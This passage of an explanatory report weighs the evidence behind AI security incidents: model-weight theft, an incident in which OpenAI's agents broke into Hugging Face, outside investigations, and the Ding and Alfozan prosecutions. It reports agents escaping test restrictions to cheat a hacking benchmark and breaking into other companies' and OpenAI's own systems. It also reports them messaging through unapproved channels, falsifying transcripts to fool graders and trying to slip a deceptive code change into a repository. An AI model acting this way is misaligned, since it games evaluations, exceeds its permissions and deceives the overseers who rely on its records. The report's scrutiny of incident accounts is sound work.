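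Even if all these accusations are correct, they show that the Chinese companies collected many answers from American models, not that they obtained any weights. There is also some weak evidence that the companies have not released copies of stolen weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have all published the weights of major models, which OpenAI and Anthropic can download and compare with their own, using tests like those of Zhu and colleagues. Neither appears to have announced a match, although both have publicly accused Chinese rivals of much less serious conduct. However, they may not have run the comparison, and it could not detect a stolen model whose weights were never published.

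### How long a copy takes to transfer

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per parameter, it would take about 4.4 hours. A ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, could transfer the one-terabyte version in a little over 13 minutes. The largest LLaMA model, at two bytes per parameter, is 130 gigabytes and would take about 17 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. These times assume that nothing else is using the connection.

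A lab that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop an overnight transfer of its weights, but it could still discover the transfer. Network logs can show which machine sent data, where, when and how much. Storage logs can show which account opened the files containing the weights. If an account read all of those files and a terabyte of data was then sent to an address the lab did not recognise, the lab would have strong evidence of theft.

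A large transfer alone does not prove theft. A lab that runs its model in 20 data centres has to send a copy to each, so it may legitimately move 20 terabytes of weights in a day. Network logs usually record the amount of data but not its content, so a terabyte leaving the lab could also be training data or a backup. To recognise a theft from transfer records, the lab has to know which transfers it intended.

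Good logs can also make a denial convincing. If a lab could show that the machines with access to its weights sent only 50 gigabytes in total to outside addresses during a suspicious month, then no full copy of a one-terabyte model could have left over the network the logs cover. When a lab denies that intruders reached its weights, as Anthropic did after Cathedral's break-in, a total like this would be much more informative than the denial alone.

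The public cannot check a reported total of the data sent out of a lab's network, because the lab and its suppliers hold the logs and have good reasons to keep them private. Publishing an extract would not help much, because readers could not tell whether it left out a relevant entry. An internet provider might confirm that a large amount of data passed between two addresses, but encryption would normally hide what the data was.

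### No confirmed theft by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found none a year earlier, and no confirmed case seems to have been reported in the news since. LLaMA and miqu leaked through people who had permission to hold the weights, and Mistral described miqu as an old model. The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned confidential documents about AI hardware and software, not a model's weights.

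The lack of public confirmation is a fairly weak reason to believe that no theft has taken place. A theft becomes public only if the lab notices it and then either announces it or fails to keep it quiet. A government that had stolen a model for its own use would have no reason to post it online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10 per cent chance that someone had stolen a leading model, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have heard of such a theft. Hearing nothing would then lower the chance of a theft only to about 8 per cent.

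The labs' defences affect both of those numbers. On 4 December the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises the report and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt a precise rating, but Anthropic's own risk report in August had already described state attackers with previously unknown methods of attack as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

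Highly skilled attackers are the most likely to succeed in stealing weights, and probably the hardest for a lab to notice. If the public would hear of only one in 20 of their thefts, hearing nothing would lower the estimated chance that a theft had happened from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

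## Forensic timelines and outside investigations

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had logs of the intrusion. Each published a forensic reconstruction, a timeline rebuilt from logs and other traces. Outsiders can rarely compare two such accounts of one incident. Over six weeks, the companies corrected each other and themselves.

### From an unknown intruder to OpenAI's admission

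Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It did not know which model the agent used and was still checking whether the agent had reached customer or partner data, but it described the software it publishes as "verified clean".

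The notice relied on Hugging Face's own monitoring and on a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face used AI to read the log, which it said took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. According to SANS, which trains security staff, the log was full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. An investigator who took all of it literally could have reported attacks that never happened.

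On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, as the source of the Hugging Face break-in. The models had got past their restrictions during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and broken in to try to pass the test.

OpenAI's admission filled the largest gap in Hugging Face's notice, using records that only OpenAI had. OpenAI sensibly called its findings preliminary. Within a week, Hugging Face corrected OpenAI's claim that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database".

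### How the two companies' records matched

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how the company made the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they warned Hugging Face.

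Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It added that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

The two credentials are weaker evidence than they look, because Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that it was replacing credentials widely as a precaution. If, for example, it had already replaced half of them, there would be a one-in-four chance that two chosen at random had both been replaced. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the companies were possibly investigating the same incident.

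The server name is better evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have little reason to leave it behind. If someone had planted it to frame OpenAI, that would not explain how Hugging Face's credentials got into files stored by OpenAI's agents. Two teams investigating different break-ins would also be very unlikely to arrive at the same outside account by chance.

A single company's logs can't provide the confirmation that comes from matching records at two companies. An intruder who controls one company's systems may be able to alter its logs, but would have to change the other company's records too to avoid a contradiction. Records held elsewhere can also contradict a company that wants to play down an incident.

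Investigators can also use two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugging Face's logs contain 900 of the agents' actions, OpenAI's contain 800, and 720 appear in both. OpenAI therefore recorded 80 per cent of the actions in Hugging Face's logs (720 ÷ 900). If it recorded the same share of all the actions, the total is about 1,000 (800 ÷ 0.8). Together the logs contain 980 different actions (900 + 800 − 720), so about 20 are missing from both.

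This estimate is reliable only if the two companies missed actions for unrelated reasons. If the stealthiest actions tend to be missing from both logs, the true total is higher than the estimate. Neither company appears to have published a comparison of the two logs, though together they have the records to make one.

The two investigations were also most independent before 20 July. After that the companies worked together, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Agreement between their later documents is therefore weaker evidence than the matches they found on 20 July.

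### Corrections in late July

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote the next day that he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he had also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. So Hugging Face had a reason to make the incident look serious, as well as the usual reason to reassure customers.

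Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of the actions, or about 44 per cent, took place on 11 July.

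Much of this detail came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The agents had been working from a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs. Its own logs alone would have shown the requests that reached its servers but much less of what the agents did between them.

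The timeline resolved the question about customers that Hugging Face had left open on 16 July. The agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. They had also read technical records of searches on the dataset server. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* points out that the timeline also corrected OpenAI's account. The agents had tried to connect to Hugging Face's main production database, but network restrictions blocked them. The five datasets were in a smaller internal database.

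On this point Hugging Face's account deserves more trust than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face knows how its own databases are arranged and has the records of the blocked connections. OpenAI had probably seen only what its models retrieved and perhaps what they wrote about it.

On 28 July OpenAI updated its announcement to say that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. They had used two of the four accounts to relay traffic or store data, and had only read from the others. OpenAI also said that the "pre-release" model in its first announcement was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

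The software developer Simon Willison quotes Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, as telling Reuters that a customer had published a way into its sandboxes that anyone on the internet could use (Willison, 2026). Bubna said that OpenAI's agent had used it, but that Modal's own platform was not compromised. A headline that the agent had "breached a second company" therefore suggested more than Bubna had confirmed. Modal has an interest in distinguishing its platform from a customer's mistake, but OpenAI later described the incident in the same way.

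In its July update, OpenAI also made an accurate but narrow statement that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI stressed that this was a distinct model with different later-stage training. The July statement remained true because the model had broken into OpenAI's systems and not Hugging Face's, but few readers would have guessed that the statement covered only the Hugging Face incident.

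### What OpenAI added in August

OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the video of the talk to reconstruct the order of events. Willison's favourite detail was that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned they already had been.

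OpenAI's security team noticed activity on OpenAI's own network six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. In its July admission, OpenAI wrote that the team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could mistake for a claim that the team had caught OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face.

The talk also added earlier and later events to the timeline. OpenAI said that agents had been exchanging messages through unapproved channels since May, and that they had continued to break into its own infrastructure after 13 July. All of this rested on OpenAI's records. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had been helping OpenAI check its understanding of what the models did on its network.

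The technical report of 26 August added details of warnings that OpenAI had missed. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, an internal team had seen the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the system that supplied the agents with software. They rebuilt the system and the tests resumed on 7 July. On 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

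OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. This admission is the most damaging part of the report, which also makes it one of the easiest to believe. It also corrects the impression left in July that the first sign of trouble came on 19 July.

The record of those earlier weeks exists partly because the responders decided to preserve the old system's storage during the rebuild. The new system no longer contained the agents' messages, but OpenAI's list of events includes files that agents had written to the old storage as early as 20 April. If the responders had wiped that storage to get the service running again, the public timeline might have begun in July.

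Even a detailed timeline can contain unexplained discrepancies. In the technical report, OpenAI puts the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, but the entry for this event in its summary quotes an agent celebrating success at 17:24:54. The 77-minute difference is too irregular to be a time zone offset. The agent may have been describing a later success, since several agents repeated one another's work, but a reader who had only the summary would get the time of the first command wrong.

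OpenAI's claims about what better safeguards would have done are harder to check than the dates it gives. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI also used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring models' ability to find such behaviour. If its current monitoring benefited from that work, detecting this incident is only weak evidence that it would detect a different one.

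### Where the accounts differ

Also on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had read OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have when it wrote its first notice.

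| | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | The agents' logs from the Modal sandbox, and its own platform logs | Its own network records, and files from an outside account | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| The intruder | "The agent" | Agents running two models, mainly the unreleased one | About 700 agents, roughly 95% running the unreleased model |
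| Main aim | To steal the test's solutions | To cheat, chiefly by finding solutions online | To learn how the test was scored |

The two views of the intrusion differ most in the number of agents. From Hugging Face's side, it could look like the work of one very busy agent. OpenAI's transcripts showed a collective in which some agents assigned tasks to others. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

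The 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which is few for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. Many agents may have joined only briefly, or Hugging Face may have recovered only part of what they did. It described the total as the actions it was "able to recover", so the figure is best treated as a minimum.

The accounts of the agents' aim differ less than they appear to in the table. Most of the agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they believed the test would also check how they had got them. OpenAI describes this too, and acknowledges that its version of the test made no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted clues about the scoring. They had better evidence than Hugging Face, which had to infer a motive largely from the agents' actions. However, a model's written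 reasoning is not a fully reliable guide to why it acts, as Anthropic conceded about its own models in September.

The timelines also begin at different points. The first action Hugging Face recovered on the Modal sandbox came about six hours before OpenAI's recorded time for an agent first running code there. Hugging Face counted ordinary submissions to the sandbox as well as commands, which may explain the gap. OpenAI also reported that agents had used exposed logins to create material on Hugging Face's site on 26 May, during unrelated work. It has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion.

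### Weights, customer data and credentials

OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Its August report describes a more serious outcome for Hugging Face's customers than Hugging Face's summary did. Hugging Face had written that the agents "accessed" five datasets, but OpenAI found that they had also taken copies, including a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. In other cases, agents moved private data, some of it encrypted, into public datasets on Hugging Face. As with DeepSeek's open database, only access records could show whether anyone else had opened those datasets.

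These copies may all have come from the five datasets, in which case the two companies agree about what the agents reached. OpenAI doesn't say which dataset each copy came from, so readers can't confirm this.

The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, which the company's notice of 16 July had not mentioned. They changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach any product. Hugging Face's description of its published software as "verified clean" therefore remained correct, but it did not rule out the copying or changing of private code.

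*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) warned about this kind of misreading ten days before OpenAI's report. Dubach noted that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that nobody had permission to change the code, and that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not mean that no data was taken. OpenAI's report then listed a "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud systems among its events, although its main text refers to "limited internal data". OpenAI gives no total that would show which description is more accurate.

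The account of the credentials changed more than any other part. On 16 July Hugging Face reported "several" credentials. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network, code, internal messaging and production databases, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. The agents could not use all of them, because Hugging Face's network restrictions kept them out of its main production database. On OpenAI's side, the agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, a number that news reports had given only as hundreds.

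OpenAI's list of events does not include a theft of model weights. However, when OpenAI says what the incident did not affect, it names customer data, product functionality and availability, but not weights. The agents had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, so an explicit statement about weights would have been useful, especially with a figure for how much data had left the network.

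OpenAI mentions weights mostly when describing its response to the incident. It announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. According to the technical report, it found and shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July. OpenAI secured the weights to stop anyone from running the models again, which was a sensible precaution but is not evidence that anyone had copied them.

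### Who checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike early in its response. OpenAI wrote that it had engaged outside advisers "to validate key findings", but this doesn't show which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. In its report, OpenAI also describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to assist its lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way, partly because it can help keep the results confidential. CrowdStrike's involvement makes a serious mistake in the timeline less likely, but readers have only OpenAI's description of the work.

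Wijk and colleagues published their report, so readers can see what they checked and where they were unsure. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, which they used for the analysis.

OpenAI first invited the outside investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out in drafts that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided more, until they had about 1,300 transcripts. The extra visits changed their conclusions substantially. For example, they initially thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it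 belonged to an agent. A report written after the first two days would also have been independent, but much less accurate.

To estimate how complete their final set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If they had matched 98 messages to agents in the set (a hypothetical number), the true share could plausibly have been between 93 and almost 100 per cent. The check would also miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting a message. The first 285 transcripts help fill that gap, because OpenAI had chosen them for signs of the attack, not for use of the board.

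The outside investigators couldn't question the unreleased model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask OpenAI for data and rely on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no signs of redaction.

### Falsified records

Some of the transcripts were unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. The agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and experimented with falsifying them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one, a command that should have produced "REAL" appears to have produced "SPOOFTEST".

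All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But their automated search had missed some known cases, and more careful fakes would be harder to spot. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents used the method on a large scale, because they would then have expected to find some fakes that were better than the crude tests but still imperfect.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the account from Wijk and colleagues. They write that the transcripts they received contained outputs that agents had altered, and they believe a grader would have used transcripts like those. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. Without an explanation from OpenAI, the outside account is more convincing because it includes an example and a count.

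Agents could have altered the message board records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held the records the day before. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in an important way. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't check the day when altering it would have been easiest.

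Hugging Face's logs can be used to check OpenAI's transcripts, because a false entry in a transcript would not change what arrived at Hugging Face's servers. If an agent's transcript showed it doing something harmless while Hugging Face recorded an attack from the same place, the forgery would be obvious. The investigators worked mainly from OpenAI's records, so someone could still compare the two.

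The investigators also had doubts about their own tools. Nobody could read over a thousand long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes in the well over a thousand pages of analysis they produced. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to slip a change into Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

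Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but admit they might have missed some. Hugging Face avoided this problem by analysing its logs with another developer's model. Having an unrelated model reread OpenAI's transcripts would take fairly little effort and could catch mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to make.

### The terms of the investigation

The New York Times criticised the terms on which the investigators worked, and the scope is the easiest of these to object to. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It did not cover how much damage the break-in caused, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled its own investigation or whether its planned changes were adequate.

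OpenAI said the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software system that day, and ended on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are reasonable for a study of that attack, but they exclude the message board's beginnings in May and the agents' deepest intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The missed alert of 27 June falls inside the period, but the agreed questions excluded how staff had responded to it. The outside report therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of its own performance, and the investigators say they did not try to.

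OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Citing intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. They edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

To deal with this, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because the investigators would damage their own reputation by saying so if they knew it was false. But it covers only material they had seen and wanted to publish, not records that OpenAI never gave them or questions they had agreed not to ask.

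Unpaid investigators can still have reasons to be gentle. The investigators write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They admit that these considerations affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The concern is realistic, because a company can refuse the next request unless a law requires an audit. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

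The published text still includes unflattering details, among them the falsified transcripts, the investigators' doubts about OpenAI's model as an analyst, and a list of what OpenAI had placed out of bounds. Its account of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July deserves a good deal of trust. It is poor evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, because nobody had asked the investigators to examine that.

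### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

For a review that METR published on 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low as of July. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

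A careful reader of the public version couldn't have made that correction. Even if every published example was accurate, the selection could still have been misleading, whether or not Anthropic intended it. The reviewers couldn't share the missing examples, but they could tell readers which way that evidence pointed. That is more helpful than a notice that material has been removed, and it need not reveal anything confidential.

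METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the conclusion may no longer hold when Anthropic builds a more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

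## Court cases, incident-reporting laws and questions from legislators

METR could review only what Anthropic agreed to show it, but a court can order a company to hand over records. Witnesses who lie in court also risk prison.

In a US criminal trial, witnesses testify under oath. A knowingly false statement on an important point is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under federal law. Both sides can obtain subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testify. Each side can also cross-examine the other's witnesses, which readers of a company's blog post can't do. For example, if a company's engineer testifies that an employee's account copied a file, the defence can ask who else knew the password, whether the server's clock was right and whether the engineer checked any other accounts.

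A court examines only what it needs to decide the charges. A trial may prove that one employee copied certain files without anyone asking whether a colleague copied others. A trial also needs a defendant, so a break-in by hackers working for a foreign government may never reach court.

### Complaints, indictments and verdicts

A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account of a suspected crime. A judge must find that it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for the suspicion, but the accused normally has no chance to respond first. An indictment comes from a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who usually hear only the prosecutors' evidence. At least 12 must agree that there is probable cause.

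A guilty verdict is much stronger evidence, because all the trial jurors must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt after the defence has had a chance to challenge the prosecution's evidence. The judge can still overturn the verdict if the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict, and the defendant can appeal.

A complaint is better evidence than an ordinary accusation because the investigator swore to it. The quotations from officials in the press release announcing the complaint are not sworn.

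### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The most thoroughly tested public account of a theft of AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

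Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The secrets concerned the chips Google designs for AI, its systems built from graphics chips, its custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list does not include model weights. Prosecutors would have had good reason to charge a theft of weights if they had found one, so Ding probably took none. His files would have helped a competitor build the machines that train a model, but would not have given it a model to run.

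News reports of the trial differ on some details. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that the copying lasted 18 months and involved thousands of documents, but the Justice Department's dates cover about a year. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) supports the shorter period, because it puts the start of the thefts three years after Ding joined Google in May 2019. "Thousands of documents" may be a mistake for thousands of pages, since a later Bloomberg Government report, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, gives the government's count of confidential documents as 105.

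The defence argued in closing that the documents Ding took were not trade secrets, Bloomberg Government reported. Under federal law, information is a trade secret only if it has value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The jury had to mark on its verdict form which documents met this test, so its verdict is evidence about the documents as well as about Ding. Few statements by AI companies about their losses have been checked in a comparable way.

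The legal position has changed several times since the first charges.

| Date | Step | Standard of proof or status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A grand jury indicts Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft | Probable cause |
| February 2025 | A new indictment has seven theft counts and seven of economic espionage | Probable cause |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury finds him guilty on all 14 counts | Beyond reasonable doubt |
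| 29 June 2026 | The judge refuses an acquittal or a new trial, but postpones a decision on whether Ding meant to benefit China's government | Theft and espionage verdicts both stand for now |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge overturns the seven espionage verdicts and upholds the seven for theft | Theft verdicts stand |
| October 2026 | Ding is appealing his conviction | Theft verdicts stand unless a higher court overturns them |

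The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* reports the original four counts. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* explains that the later indictment charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. The espionage verdicts therefore did not concern any additional stolen material.

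To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In January, the Justice Department cited his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and said he had intended to benefit two entities that China's government controlled. Judge Vince Chhabria later considered the same trial evidence and ruled it insufficient to prove such intent or knowledge. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

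The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* first gives the reason as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China. That is not quite the legal test, which the article states correctly in its next paragraph. In an earlier ruling reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria had held that the theft didn't have to be sponsored or coordinated by a foreign government. Someone acting alone could commit economic espionage, but prosecutors would still have to prove the required intent or knowledge.

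Readers can easily find an outdated version of the result. The Justice Department has not updated its announcement of the espionage convictions since the day of the verdict. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) was accurate in June, but less than eight weeks later Ding had won an acquittal on half the counts. Before relying on a report of a conviction, readers can search for the defendant's name with "appeal" or "overturned".

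The US government has also sanctioned organisations tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* attributes the decision to the State Department and describes the targets as Ding's business network. Officials do not need a jury verdict to impose sanctions, so the decision does not restore the finding about China's government that the judge overturned.

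### The recording device at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is at a much earlier stage. Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined the company in July 2025. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October 2026 on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. He is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier and that the recorder's contents were encrypted. On several dates, cameras had shown Alfozan, the man arrested, near the room, which he was not authorised to enter.

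According to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. The footage from before the discovery is therefore circumstantial. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a news site's summary of another Justice Department release, describes more direct allegations. On 5 October, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID. If prosecutors prove this, it will be harder to explain innocently than his walking past a door.

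A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* overstates what the footage shows. It describes the images as showing Alfozan planting a hidden recorder on 5 October, but according to the dates in the complaint, OpenAI had already found the recorder behind the television by then. The caption also presents the prosecution's case as fact.

Trying to use the device is enough for the charge, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone recorded a secret. The public evidence also does not show that anyone listened to a recording. Tucker reported that the complaint does not detail what Alfozan might have wanted to do with one. FBI Director Kash Patel said the aim was to capture communications about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and a recorder in that room might well have picked up such conversations. Neither Tucker's account of the complaint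 nor Patel's statement is evidence of a buyer.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It said this while the FBI was still investigating. The statement also does not cover overheard conversations, the loss that a hidden microphone makes most likely. According to the complaint, staff used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans.

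Later hearings have dealt with whether Alfozan should be jailed before trial. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered him held on 19 October as a flight risk, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), summarising CNBC, quotes the defence's motion as saying that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete.

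The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge granted Alfozan bail because there was insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government. That is a setback for the espionage theory, but he is not charged with espionage, and a bail ruling does not decide whether he planted the recorder. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED reported that they were due to argue the request on 3 December.

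Ding's case suggests some caution about the officials' remarks on Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors persuaded a jury that Ding had meant to help a foreign government, but the judge still found their evidence too weak. Prosecutors have not yet brought such a charge against Alfozan.

### What the reporting laws cover

Neither prosecution depended on a law requiring AI companies to report incidents. Several such laws now exist, but they differ on whether a company must report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody.

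California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". If intruders copied all the weights of a lab's best model and injured no one, that clause would not require a report. If someone used the copy a year later in an attack that killed a person, the lab would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering that link.

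An injury requirement keeps trivial events out of the system, but it is badly suited to the theft of model weights. A lab can't see what a thief does with a stolen model, so it may never learn that the model contributed to an injury. If it does learn, it will be too late for the authorities to prevent that injury.

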